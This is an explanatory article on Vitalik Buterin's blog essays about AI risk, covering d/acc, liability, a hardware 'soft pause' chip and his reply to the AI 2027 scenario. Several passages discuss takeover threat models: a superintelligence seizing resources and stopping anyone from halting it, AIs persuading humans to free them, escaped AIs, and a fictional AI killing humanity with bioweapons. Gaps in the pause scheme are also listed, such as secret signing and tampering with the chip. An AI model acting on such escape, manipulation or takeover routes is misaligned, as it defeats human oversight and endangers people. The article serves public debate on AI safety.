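# Vitalik Buterin's blog and its essays on AI risk: history and contents

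## What is Vitalik Buterin's blog, and how did it come to cover AI risk?

Vitalik Buterin (born 1994) is a Russian-Canadian programmer and writer who co-founded Ethereum, a blockchain that began running in 2015. Since December 2016 he has kept a personal blog of long essays, first at vitalik.ca and now at vitalik.eth.limo. For its first seven years the blog dealt mostly with cryptography, group decision-making, and the funding of public goods. Public goods, such as open-source software, benefit many people, but markets tend to underfund them because the maker cannot charge everyone who benefits. On 27 November 2023 he posted *My techno-optimism*, his first essay there on the dangers of AI. In it he set out d/acc, his programme of speeding up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. He has written regularly about AI on the blog since then.

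A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, under rules that let them agree on each new entry without a bank or government vouching for it. Bitcoin, the first, tracks who owns how much of a currency. In late 2013 Buterin, then nineteen, proposed that the ledger should also hold programs, called smart contracts. Every participating computer runs these programs in the same way, and the programs can receive and pay out money. The media scholar Nathan Schneider tells the story in his introduction and notes to Buterin's *Proof of Stake* (2022), a collection of the essays. Buterin and his collaborators raised over $18 million by selling tokens before the network existed, and he insisted on a nonprofit foundation when colleagues wanted a company. He had started writing before he proposed the network. In 2011 he asked on an online forum whether anyone would pay him in bitcoin to write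 about bitcoin. Someone did, and he went on to co-found *Bitcoin Magazine*.

### One author, no editor

The blog's index sorts the posts into categories that run from cryptography to philosophy. In a 2022 post, Buterin goes through the contents of the 40-litre backpack he travels with. In a February 2021 post, he describes betting against Donald Trump on a blockchain prediction market (a market in claims that pay out if some event happens), mostly after Trump had already lost the 2020 election. His position grew to $308,249 and earned him $56,803, and he used the experience to work out why other traders had left the profit unclaimed. He often tries something himself and then writes up the mechanics at length. *Digital minimalism*, posted on 31 October 2026, reports another such experiment, on his own use of social media.

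Buterin alone decides what appears on the blog and when. It has no formal peer review, but he shows drafts to other people and thanks them by name. For *My techno-optimism*, he thanked Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that expects superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all mental abilities) to be fatal by default. He also thanked Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder who funds work on AI safety, and Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at the venture firm of Marc Andreessen, whose views the essay answers. These reviewers disagree with one another, but the list of names doesn't show what they objected to or whether Buterin changed the essay in response.

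Buterin releases the blog's text and his own images under the WTFPL, a licence that lets anyone reuse them with essentially no conditions. He keeps the posts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in a public repository where he invites readers to submit corrections and translations.

The site has no comment section, so people argue about the essays on X, on LessWrong (a forum that hosts much of the debate on AI risk), or on their own sites. Two days after the first AI essay, for instance, the scientist Michael Nielsen published *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023) on his personal site. Buterin talks to readers through social networks, and writes that for much of 2026 he has posted mostly through Firefly, a program that sends one message to X, Bluesky, Farcaster and Lens at once. Someone who reads only the blog sees readers' objections to an essay only if Buterin takes them up in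 a later post.

### How the site reaches a reader

The blog's odd-looking address reflects the unusual way Buterin publishes it. Its pages are fixed, with no database behind them, so he can put the whole folder on IPFS, a network of computers that store and pass on files for one another. An ordinary web address identifies a machine, and the reader gets whatever that machine sends. IPFS instead labels each file with a hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. Changing one letter of an essay changes the hash, so a reader who has the hash can check that the file is the right one no matter who supplied it.

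Hashes are hard to remember, so the blog also has a name in the Ethereum Name Service, a registry of names ending in ".eth" that is held on the Ethereum blockchain. The entry for vitalik.eth stores the hash of the blog's current version, and only the holder of the matching cryptographic key can change that entry. When Buterin adds a post, he uploads the new folder and updates the entry.

Most browsers don't support .eth names, so readers can use the eth.limo gateway. When a reader types vitalik.eth.limo, the gateway looks up vitalik.eth on Ethereum, fetches the files from IPFS and returns them as a normal web page. The gateway is the weak point because eth.limo is a conventional domain whose operator could go offline or send the wrong page. Readers can avoid relying on eth.limo by using a different gateway or fetching the files directly.

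The blog moved from vitalik.ca to vitalik.eth.limo between 2022, when *Proof of Stake* still credited the essays to the old address, and the summer of 2023, when people replying to his latest post were already linking to the new one. Buterin presumably moved it because he favours decentralisation. In a note to the book, Schneider describes the domain name system, which includes .ca, as a centralised component of an otherwise decentralised internet, and the Ethereum Name Service as a replacement for it. Buterin gives a similar reason for switching to Firefly, which he took up mainly to support decentralised networks.

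### Seven years with almost no AI

In the blog's index from December 2016 to November 2023, only one title mentions AI. That post, from December 2022, describes a quick experiment in coding with a chatbot and is unrelated to AI risk.

Buterin's references to other writers show, more clearly than his post titles, that he had been reading people who worry about AI long before he wrote about their main worry on his own site. In an April 2019 essay on free speech, he draws on Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is the best-known proponent of the view that superintelligence will probably kill everyone. He also quotes Slate Star Codex, the blog of the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, who has written about AI risk for years. In the post on his election bets, he says he first found Yudkowsky's case for trusting one's own reasoning arrogant, but later came to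 see some wisdom in it.

What the blog did contain was a good deal of thinking about power, and several of those essays supplied parts for the later ones.

The most technical is *On Collusion* (April 2019), where Buterin asks why so many online voting and funding schemes fail in similar ways once money is at stake. He explains part of the problem with a simple game. Three players start with equal shares of a prize, and any two can outvote the third. A and B can agree to take half each and leave C with nothing. C then offers A two thirds and keeps one third, which is better for both. B, now with nothing, offers C two thirds and keeps one third, and so on without end. Every game of this kind has at least one stable outcome (a Nash equilibrium) if players act only as individuals, but this game has none once they can form coalitions. Buterin suggests this may be why politics has no final settlement.

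He then applies the point to public goods, using the example of a series of blog posts that gives a small benefit to each of 10,000 people. Almost nobody will give the author a dollar for a few cents' worth of benefit, so a funding scheme has to let each reader direct a dollar to the author while paying much less than a dollar. But then an attacker with 10,000 fake accounts can direct dollars to himself at the same discount until the fund is empty. If the scheme excludes fake accounts, he can pay real people a cent each to direct the dollars to him. Any scheme that helps scattered people act together will also help those who are already acting together, unless it can tell the two groups apart.

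So the scheme has to verify that each account belongs to a different person, and it has to stop that person from selling the account. To prevent selling, Buterin proposes letting voters secretly replace the key that controls their vote, so that a buyer never knows whether the key he paid for still works. Somebody then has to count the votes without revealing which voters replaced their keys. Buterin's solution is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else. It lets the person counting prove that the published total follows from the ballots without showing any of them. Voters still have to trust that person to keep their secrets, but they no longer have to trust him to count honestly.

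*Coordination, Good and Bad* (September 2020) generalises this. Buterin argues that everyone cooperating is better than everyone acting for themselves, but that each step towards more cooperation is not necessarily an improvement, because a group that learns to cooperate may use the skill against everybody outside it. His examples include price-fixing cartels and citizens sacrificing themselves for Germany or Japan in the Second World War. He defends decentralisation because it puts barriers in the way of harmful collusion and leaves outsiders able to organise a response when the barriers fail. Much of the political side of d/acc, which came three years later, applies the same argument to a company or government that controls the strongest AI.

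In a December 2021 essay on bulldozers and vetocracy, Buterin proposed a political axis running from societies where one actor can do large, disruptive things without permission to societies where many parties can each block such actions. One can use the axis to argue, for example, that the physical world has too much vetocracy and the digital world has too many bulldozers. The AI debate fits the axis fairly well, since one camp wants to build without permission and the other wants someone to be able to veto what gets built.

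Two essays from the summer of 2023 are more closely related to AI. Worldcoin, an identity project co-founded by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, launched on 24 July. It scans people's irises to establish that each account belongs to a different human. Buterin published a long assessment the same day, after showing it to the Worldcoin team. He defines proof of personhood as a limited form of identity, which establishes that a real person controls an account and that nobody else's account belongs to the same person, ideally without revealing who that person is. TradingView's *Worldcoin token launch sparks response from Vitalik Buterin* (2023) noted that AI was part of the case for such systems, because software that passes for human makes it harder to know who is real. Buterin thought the goal valuable but had four worries about the method: privacy, access to the scanning device, control by the firms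 that make it, and security, including the risk of 3D-printed fake people. He attributed some of these problems to Worldcoin's own choices and some to biometrics in general.

The evidence on how such systems fare in practice is discouraging. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) traces the history of Idena, a blockchain that tried to give each person exactly one identity, from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Idena did verify that participants were human, but pools of accounts quickly formed behind the scenes, and "puppeteers" controlled most of them, at best paying people to turn up periodically and prove that they were unique. Buterin had described nearly this failure in 2019, when he warned that a service holding users' keys could vote in their place without anyone noticing. This matters for AI because one hope Ohlhaver and colleagues mention is that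 proof of personhood could let the public govern AI systems democratically, which it could not do if puppeteers controlled the votes.

In August 2023 he turned to Community Notes, the feature on X through which users attach corrections to misleading posts. A majority vote would let the larger political camp win each dispute. The algorithm instead looks for notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree. It models each rating roughly as

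rating ≈ μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

where μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous user u is in general, and fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the user and the note on a scale the algorithm infers from the data, which turns out to resemble left against right. The product at the end soaks up partisan applause: a left-wing note that left-wing users like gets a high value there. What remains, iₙ, is the note's appeal across the divide, and X shows the note if this number passes a threshold of about 0.4. Buterin admired the design, and also that X publishes the code and the data so that outsiders can rerun the calculation. It became one of his examples of info defence, his term for tools that help people resist deception where it is disputed who the attacker is.

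### AI risk away from the blog

He had shown interest in the subject elsewhere for nearly a decade. When he first presented Ethereum on stage, in Miami in early 2014, he ended his list of possible uses with Skynet, the AI that turns on its makers in the *Terminator* films. Schneider reports that Buterin kept repeating the joke.

Buterin took up the subject seriously two years later in *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More* (Buterin, 2016), posted on Medium on 4 July 2016 with thanks to Tallinn. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. Cryptoeconomics is the design of incentives that keep a blockchain's participants honest. Buterin argued that the two fields share the problem of controlling a very smart and unpredictable system with simple rules that nobody can easily change afterwards. A superintelligent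 machine told to cure cancer, he wrote, may reason that killing everyone is the most reliable method. Blockchain designers face the same problem on a smaller scale, since their fixed rules have to hold against clever people hunting for loopholes. In his comparison, AI safety is about agents with an IQ of 150 controlling agents with an IQ of 6,000, and cryptoeconomics is about agents with an IQ of 5 controlling agents with an IQ of 150.

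He had a fresh case to hand. The DAO, a venture fund built out of smart contracts, had raised about $150 million, and in June 2016 a hacker had used a flaw in its code to start withdrawing the money. Buterin drew several lessons for people working on AI:

- The rules of the DAO imposed a long delay on every action, and only because of this did the community have time to respond. He called such deliberate slowness underappreciated.
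- Designers can give human curators enough power to rescue a system but too little to do great harm with it, which he likened to research on AI that people can safely interrupt.
- Proving in general that a program is "honest" is impossible, but one can prove narrower things, for example that it cannot take a certain action in less than seven days.
- Separate teams should build the same component independently, so that one team's oversight does not pass through the whole system.

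He also thought blockchain designers could learn from decision theories popular among AI-safety researchers, in which agents cooperate because they can read each other's source code.

The analogy is suggestive but has a central flaw. Simple rules only bought time for people at least as clever as the hacker to save the DAO's money by rewriting the ledger, which Buterin urged them to do. Humans with an IQ of 150 facing an AI with an IQ of 6,000 would have nobody comparable to the AI to call on for help. The essay's point about delay survives this objection, and Buterin later proposed buying time with AI too.

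Few people seem to have noticed the piece. Emerson Spartz reposted it five years later on the EA Forum, a site for effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers), where it drew three comments. He introduced it as important but little known, and offered $100 for any post that applied ideas from crypto to existential risk and received 25 upvotes.

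By then Buterin was also a large donor, partly because of tokens he had not asked for. The makers of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him about half of their total supply as a publicity stunt. In the spring of 2021 the price rose sharply, making his holding worth billions of dollars on paper. He destroyed most of it and gave away much of the rest, including large blocks to a COVID relief fund in India and to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, especially AI. The gifts were worth less in practice than on paper, because selling that many tokens pushes the price down. Some of the money for India later came back to him and went into Balvi, his fund for pandemic defences. Balvi volunteers are among the reviewers of *My techno-optimism*.

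The institute set up fellowships in his name for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in "AI existential safety". The EA Forum's page *Vitalik Buterin* lists only a few items, including these fellowships and a gift of $54 million in ether, Ethereum's currency, to GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities and works mainly on global health. AI was one of several causes he supported, and it was not yet what he talked about most. The Lex Fridman Podcast's *Vitalik Buterin*, an interview of nearly three hours from 2021, spends seventeen minutes on the Shiba Inu story and five on AI safety, according to its contents list.

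In the spring of 2023 Buterin convened Zuzalu, a temporary village in Montenegro where about 200 people lived together for two months. Its programme included cryptography, longevity and AI. The first supporters of d/acc later came from these circles, and d/acc covers much the same mix of topics.

### October and November 2023

On 16 October 2023 Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He co-wrote one of the first popular web browsers and co-founded the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, a major investor in both crypto and AI. He holds that technology, driven by free markets, is the source of nearly all human progress, and that the enemy is stagnation. He lists ideas that he thinks have demoralised society for sixty years, including "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics". He argues that slowing AI down will cause deaths that it could have prevented, and he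 calls such deaths "a form of murder". His "patron saints" include the pseudonymous founder of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology, including AI, to progress as fast as possible.

The reaction was large and split. Buterin counted the economists Noah Smith, Robin Hanson and Joshua Gans among the more positive respondents and the journalist Ezra Klein among the more negative. His own position was awkward. He had made his name and fortune building a technology without asking permission, and he shared Andreessen's enthusiasm for what technology had done. But he had also spent years reading, and more recently funding, the people whose central concern was on Andreessen's list.

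On 17 November, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman had returned and most of the board had left. The directors' only public explanation was that Altman had not been consistently candid with them, and people immediately argued over whether fear of dangerous AI had motivated the dismissal. Buterin did not claim to know, but he wrote that many of the discussions around the dispute centred on superintelligent AI and the possibility that OpenAI was moving too fast. He saw it as the quarrel over the manifesto taking place inside a company, and he posted his answer within a week of Altman's return.

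## What do the two essays that set out d/acc argue?

*My techno-optimism* starts with a case for technology that Andreessen could agree with. Buterin shows a chart of life expectancy over the past century, in which both world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward appear as dips that are small compared with the overall rise. He concludes that delaying technology by even a decade does enormous harm, and he is uneasy about proposals to slow it down.

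Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about how the gains came about. New technology often repairs the damage that older technology caused, but in Buterin's examples people had to choose to repair it. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap after worry about the climate had drawn engineers, companies and public money to them for decades. So he thinks people should choose the direction of technology as well as its speed, and he does not expect the pursuit of profit to lead in a good direction.

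### Why AI is different

Buterin thinks AI is a new kind of mind that may become smarter than ours, and he compares it with humans overtaking monkeys. He therefore doesn't think we can infer much about AI from past technologies, which have always had opponents who, on balance, turned out wrong.

Buterin's greatest fear is human extinction. He argues that whatever a superintelligence wants, it will probably get more of it by acquiring resources and making sure nobody can stop it. Humans occupy those resources and might try to stop it. Nobody knows how to make an AI care about people in a way that would hold up in situations its makers did not foresee. Buterin calls this a speculative story with many steps, but says it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine-learning researchers put the chance of AI killing everyone at 5–10% on average. His own estimate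 was about 10% in 2023. He lowered it to 8 or 9% in a 2024 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, because progress over the past year had felt smaller to him than the year before.

Buterin also argues that survival might not be enough. He asked people to name a fictional future with superintelligence that they would like to live in, and the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels. Humans in these books live long and comfortable lives, but superintelligent Minds run everything, and Buterin thinks the humans are effectively pets. In *Star Trek*, people still give the computers orders. He doubts this could last, because civilisations that let the machines decide would outcompete the others, and the machines might persuade people to free them. He compares this to an adult who is legally the slave of an eight-year-old and could surely persuade the child to sign a release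 form after enough conversation.

Nielsen objects that chess programs are far stronger than any human and show no sign of taking over the world championship. But the championship's rules keep the programs out, and nobody enforces a similar rule between rival companies or armies. Nielsen grants that Buterin's argument has some truth but thinks it applies more narrowly.

Buterin's remaining fear is that human rulers could use AI to entrench their power. In the past, even a despot could watch only so many people, and he needed officials and soldiers who might refuse his orders. AI can now do the surveillance, and robots can replace the soldiers. Buterin notes that OpenAI served over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and he worries that 500 people could control a country with the same kind of tools. Opponents of earlier tyrannies could regroup somewhere out of reach, but a regime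 with this much surveillance might prevent that and last forever.

### Mountains and castles

Buterin's response starts from the offence–defence balance, meaning how easy a given set of technologies makes attack compared with defence. When attack is easy, people need a strong protector, who may then rule them, whereas small communities can govern themselves when defence is easy. His main example is Switzerland, which leaves much power to its cantons, decides major questions by referendum, and has mountains that make it hard to invade. He adds Zomia, a highland region of Southeast Asia where, according to the anthropologist James C. Scott, stateless peoples kept their independence largely because of the terrain. He contrasts these places with the open Eurasian steppe.

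These cases illustrate the idea but don't prove it, since Buterin picked them and plenty of mountainous countries have had brutal rulers. In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) himself says he does not want the defence of feudal lords in their castles. A castle protects its owner, who can then dominate everyone outside the walls. Protective technology therefore helps freedom only if ordinary people can use it, which is why the "d" in d/acc also stands for decentralisation and democracy.

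The rest of the idea is older. Effective altruists had long recommended differential technology development, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, and Buterin tells them that d/acc is a rebranding of it with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. He divides protective technology into four fields:

- Physical defence includes infrastructure that survives a crisis. Most deaths from a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, and Starlink's satellites have helped keep Ukraine online.
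- Biological defence includes air filtering, which slows any airborne virus, even one that nobody has identified yet.
- Cyber defence covers attacks where reasonable people agree who the attacker is. With a zero-knowledge proof, for example, someone can show a website that she is a unique citizen of a country without revealing which citizen she is, so the site can keep out fake accounts without tracking anybody.
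- Info defence, for the disputed cases, includes prediction markets. During the OpenAI crisis, one on Altman's future helped outsiders judge how much each new revelation mattered.

In the 2025 essay, Buterin imagines how this would work in a pandemic in 2042. An update lets pocket air testers detect the new virus. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay home if they test positive. Because filters already clean most indoor air, this is enough that each case leads to fewer than one new case, and the outbreak dies out without any government mandate.

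### One AI project or many

This leaves open who should build superintelligence. Many people who worry about AI want a single international body to build it, or want one AI to make the world safe with a single act. Buterin thinks too many plans give a few people "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they will use it well, and the OpenAI board's failed attempt to dismiss Altman did not reassure him.

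He also ran nine small polls, asking about three possible monopolists (a company, a government and a multinational body) on each of three platforms. Respondents chose between letting the monopolist have advanced AI ten years before everyone else and delaying it by ten years for everyone. Delay won all nine polls, seven of them by at least two to one. Buterin argues that the consistent results make up for the small samples.

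Nine poll results in the same direction are unlikely to be a fluke, but they could all share the same bias. Nielsen points out that people who follow Buterin tend to like alternatives to state-run currency, so one would expect them to dislike central control. The polls also left out the option of letting everybody build AI at once. They are decent evidence that Buterin's followers distrust a monopoly whoever holds it, but almost no evidence about the wider public. The results lead Buterin to ask whether banning the most advanced AI research outright, and requiring the models that remain legal to be open source, might be more popular than licensing a few companies.

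The usual alternative to a monopoly is many competing AIs that keep each other in check. Buterin doubts that this balance would hold, based on his experience with Ethereum. Its participants run the network with interchangeable programs, called clients, written by separate teams. If most of them use the same client, one bug can disrupt the whole network. The share of one client, Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45%, but only because people campaigned for the change. Buterin reasons that if a community that believes in decentralisation has to work this hard at it, companies racing to build superintelligence are unlikely to stay evenly matched on their own.

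In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin explains why a small lead could grow. If every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between them stay constant. If smarter AIs also improve faster, the leader's advantage grows. As an invented example, suppose an AI at level 10 grows by 10% a year and one at level 9 by 9%, with each growth rate rising in proportion to the level. After nine years the leader is at 100 and its rival at 47. A sudden discovery could widen the gap even faster. Nielsen agrees with Buterin, since information markets often end with one winner. Buterin adds that even if several superintelligences stayed in balance, humans would still be pets.

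### Merging with the machines

Buterin proposes keeping humans involved in the AI's thinking. He would start with tools such as an AI version of Photoshop, in which the artist and the machine take turns improving a picture. But he expects somebody to build a superintelligence eventually, unless a world government can find every small group with a few graphics chips. A person using tools by hand could not keep up with a mind a thousand times faster. He therefore wants brain–computer interfaces, which could shorten the exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds. After that he wants biological improvements to the brain, and perhaps finally a way for people to upload their minds to computers. Because brain–computer interfaces could read and write thoughts, he would like an open-source movement to lead the work.

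Buterin's argument against *Star Trek* also counts against this plan. If civilisations that insist on human control lose out to competitors, a merged mind that waits for its slow human half should lose out too. A faster connection doesn't make neurons faster. Only the later steps, improving or uploading the brain itself, would remove the handicap, and those are the most distant and the hardest to reverse. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, suspects that merging is a vain hope. Nielsen worries about who would control the merged minds. He could in principle change his open-source browser, but in practice he takes what its makers give him, and he expects such dependence to grow as technology becomes a larger part of us. Other readers objected that people who want to preserve human values should begin by leaving human minds as they are.

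Buterin argues that d/acc gives developers something useful and potentially profitable to build, whereas the AI-safety movement mostly tells them to stop. Nielsen found this practical argument fairly compelling.

### Can defence keep up?

Wiblin says the essay may be the only thing that Andreessen and one of the best-known accounts warning of AI doom have both shared approvingly. Buterin explains that he took both sides' fears seriously: that AI will kill everyone, and that a world government will use AI to control everyone. People still found weaknesses in the essay.

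Several readers pointed out that smog and ozone loss did their damage slowly, so people had decades to respond. A hostile superintelligence might leave nobody to build the next version. If extra computing power brings steeply diminishing gains in ability, humans who hold most of the chips and weapons could use weaker, trusted AIs to contain a stronger one that escapes, but they probably could not if one discovery can put an AI far ahead. In the interview, Buterin treats that sudden jump as the worst case, so his own view of AI strengthens the objection.

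Defence may also lose in some fields. An AI that learns to manipulate people gets clear feedback, because they either do what it wants or they don't. An AI that protects them has to tell manipulation from honest persuasion, and philosophers haven't been able to define the difference. Buterin replied in the interview that one field favouring attackers does not doom the whole approach. That seems right for burglary or spam, but it is less reassuring for engineered pandemics, where a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

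Nielsen doubts that technologies can be sorted into offensive and defensive. Many nuclear powers call their weapons defensive, and a country can kill people by withholding a vaccine, though nobody would call the vaccine a weapon. Buterin had anticipated this objection, and compares "defence" to "freedom", which is also a useful concept with vague boundaries. His answer works for air filters, but he is warier of military technology, because a device built to defend Ukraine may be used a year later in a different war.

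A day later, Nielsen added his biggest worry, "recipes for ruin", his term for technologies that are simple to make, could destroy civilisation, and remain harmless only because nobody knows how to make them. If any exist, the only protection may be never to discover them, and d/acc has no method for that. He also asks who will pay for defence, since safety is a public good. The makers of the COVID vaccines, for example, captured almost none of the value they created.

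### The concession of January 2025

In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin says the most compelling criticism came from the AI-safety community. These critics argue that there is time to build defences if strong AI is fifty years away, but not if human-level AI is three years away and superintelligence follows three years later. In that case, somebody also has to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin admits that his 2023 essay offered little on how to do this beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence. He therefore asks which regulation he would support if the risk were high and superintelligence perhaps five years away.

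Buterin has two reservations about regulation. First, rules tend to fit the technology of the day. California's SB-1047 bill applied to models that cost over $100 million to train, and soon after, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million. Second, governments usually exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. He looks for measures that avoid both problems as far as possible.

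### Liability

The milder measure is to let victims sue. Buterin considers four possible defendants.

Buterin likes user liability best, because the user decides what the AI does. He expects users who may have to pay for damage to avoid AIs that act on their own and to want tools that follow their intentions closely, which he compares to "mecha suits for the human mind". The problem is that a user may be poor or anonymous. Buterin replies that the average customer of an AI company is neither, so the company still has a reason to build products that won't get its customers sued. But he accepts that someone with money must also have a reason to be careful.

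He therefore considers liability for deployers, who offer a model as a service, and developers, who build it. Both are hard to hold responsible for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but he expects the most powerful models to be closed. He thinks of this liability as a tax on control, under which a company may build something it controls but must use part of that control for the public's benefit.

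His most original suggestion is to make the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it and causes harm. If an AI broke into a laboratory's computers and used its machines to make a virus, the laboratory would be liable. Every firm with dangerous equipment would then have a reason to secure it against any AI, no matter who developed it. This partly answers Nielsen's question about who will pay for defence.

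Liability is limited in the cases that worry Buterin most, because nobody can sue after an extinction, and a catastrophe that kills millions would bankrupt any defendant before the victims were compensated. Firms that can lose only what they own will do too little to prevent damage on that scale. Buterin concedes that liability doesn't cover armies either. He also warns against applying it everywhere, because fear of lawsuits would drive small innovators away.

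### The soft pause

If liability were too weak, Buterin would support having the ability to impose a soft pause, which would cut the world's available AI computing power by 90–99% for one to two years. He thinks a year of work in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

Manufacturers would put a small tamper-resistant chip into industrial AI hardware but not into consumer laptops. To keep running, the hardware would need three new digital signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would not be specific to a device, so the same three would work for every machine in the world. Any one of the bodies could therefore pause all of this hardware by not signing.

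This design makes it hard to exempt particular users, because the signatures that keep an army's machines running also work for everybody else's. A government that orders data centres to close, by contrast, can quietly exempt its army. One loophole is that the three bodies could sign in secret and give the result to a single user. Buterin's optional fix is for the chip to also require a zero-knowledge proof that the signatures have appeared on a public blockchain. He counts the inconvenience of the weekly check as another advantage, because it would create resistance to extending the scheme to laptops.

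The scheme leaves other gaps:

- It does not cover chips that factories made before it began, or chips from a country that refuses to join. Inspectors could look for them, but only where governments let them in.
- A state with enough time and skill might remove or fool the chip, or steal the signing keys.
- Any one of the three bodies can stop the world's AI hardware, by mistake or as blackmail. Requiring two signatures out of three would reduce this danger, but two bodies could then overrule one that wanted a pause.
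- Somebody still has to recognise the critical moment. The chip is no help if the warning signs are unclear or the signers disagree about them.
- The remaining 1–10% of computing power may be enough to run a dangerous model that already exists, although Buterin thinks a tenfold or hundredfold cut could decide a fight against it.

The proposal conflicts somewhat with the rest of d/acc, since three organisations would hold a switch that affects everyone. Buterin would have to argue that they can only stop all the machines together, and cannot use the switch to gain an advantage. He prefers his proposal to that of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to win the AI race and then force limits on China.

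Buterin calls both liability and the pause temporary stopgaps. He expects laptops to be able to do in about five years what supercomputers can do today, and control chips in industrial hardware would not cover laptops. The pause would allow time to finish the d/acc defences, so his argument depends on those defences working by the time laptops catch up.

### What followed

Some people did start building under the new name. Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator whose co-founder Matt Clifford had helped lead the first AI Safety Summit, launched a programme for defensive technology after reading the 2023 essay. It paid founders' living costs for twelve weeks in return for an option to invest $250,000 in each company. In November 2024, Devcon, Ethereum's main developer conference, hosted a full day on d/acc, which covered topics from vaccines to brain interfaces and ended with a panel (Buterin,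 Hanson and Dourado, 2024, *d/acc closing panel*). Buterin was pleased that specialists from distant fields took a real interest in each other's work. His 2025 essay also lists open-source vaccines, Community Notes and prediction markets as progress, but all three existed before he coined the term, so they are weak evidence of its influence.

Buterin continued his argument with e/acc in April 2026, when he debated Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the movement under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Buterin agrees with e/acc that regulators approve medicines too slowly, and he had described d/acc as a more selective subspecies of e/acc. But he objects to its enthusiasm for military technology, which he thinks makes sense only if the strongest country, now and in the future, is reliably on the right side. In the 2025 essay he also addresses people who want to accelerate everything but keep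 it decentralised. He writes that they may prevent one group from ruling the world, but if attack remains easier than defence, the danger of catastrophe will persist, and someone may eventually offer protection and stay in charge permanently.

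## How does Buterin answer those who expect one AI project to decide the future?

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published AI 2027, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and the future then depends on one project. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is racing a Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain slows down in time to make its AI safe in one ending, but in the other it keeps racing and an AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone in 2030. Buterin replied on his blog in July 2025 with *My response to AI 2027*. Kokotajlo reposted the essay on LessWrong that month with his own annotations, under the title *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), and other researchers commented below it.

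Buterin disputes the final step of AI 2027, in which everyone dies. Most critics had attacked the scenario's speed. He also expects progress to take longer, but he accepts the fast timeline for the sake of argument and leaves aside whether superintelligence is dangerous by default. Even in the bad ending, the scenario's chart shows cancer and ageing cured and mind uploading available by 2029. Yet only the leading AI gains godlike powers, while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were. Buterin asks what would happen if both sides got the new technology.

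### Engineered disease

In the bad ending, Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading bioweapons in major cities and lets them infect almost everyone. It then triggers them with a chemical spray, and drones kill the survivors.

Buterin would stack several defences against this. He guesses that cleaner indoor air, from filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light, would cut transmission by a factor of 4. Devices that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they can isolate, would cut it by 3. Even a crude boost to the immune defences of the airways would add a factor of 1.5. Together these give

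4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Measles is among the most contagious diseases known, with one case infecting roughly 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune. An 18-fold reduction would bring that down to between 0.7 and 1, so measles would just about stop spreading. Buterin puts the overall reduction at perhaps 10- to 20-fold. At the low end, measles would still spread, with each case infecting 1.2 to 1.8 people.

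The result depends heavily on adoption. If each measure reaches only 80% of the situations in which people infect one another, the factors shrink to about 2.5, 2.1 and 1.4, which multiply to roughly 7. Measles then spreads again, with each case infecting 1.6 to 2.5 people. Multiplying the factors also assumes that the measures work independently, but they may fail in the same places, since neither office filters nor staying at home does much to protect the people an infected person lives with.

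An attacker could also design a virus that the tests miss, which would remove the factor of 3 and leave only a sixfold total reduction. Buterin's answer is equipment that reads any viral sequence in the environment, including ones nobody has seen before, whereas PCR tests find only sequences their makers already know. If installed, this equipment would make it hard to infect the whole world unnoticed. He admits that his figures don't cover mosquito-sized drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules), but he thinks neither could kill everyone suddenly.

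Buterin argues only that an AI already in a powerful position might not risk an attack with a high chance of partly failing, not that humans would win such a war. Kokotajlo accepts that real events would probably be messier than his scenario, which he and his co-authors had kept short and simple. But he still thinks humanity would lose, because France could protect its power grid from hackers and its people from viruses and still face an army of robots that the world's two largest economies had built. Kaveh (2026) has since disputed the same step on logistical grounds in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, arguing that nobody could prepare a synchronised worldwide attack unnoticed.

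### Hacking

Buterin says the defences against disease depend on three further conditions:

- Local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security, and they are not all puppets of Consensus-1.
- Consensus-1 cannot hack every country's or city's defences at once.
- Consensus-1 does not control public discussion so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

Buterin thinks local control may or may not happen, depending on whether governments build on local and open-source technology or all rely on one contractor such as Palantir. He spends more time on the other two conditions because pessimists usually treat them as hopeless.

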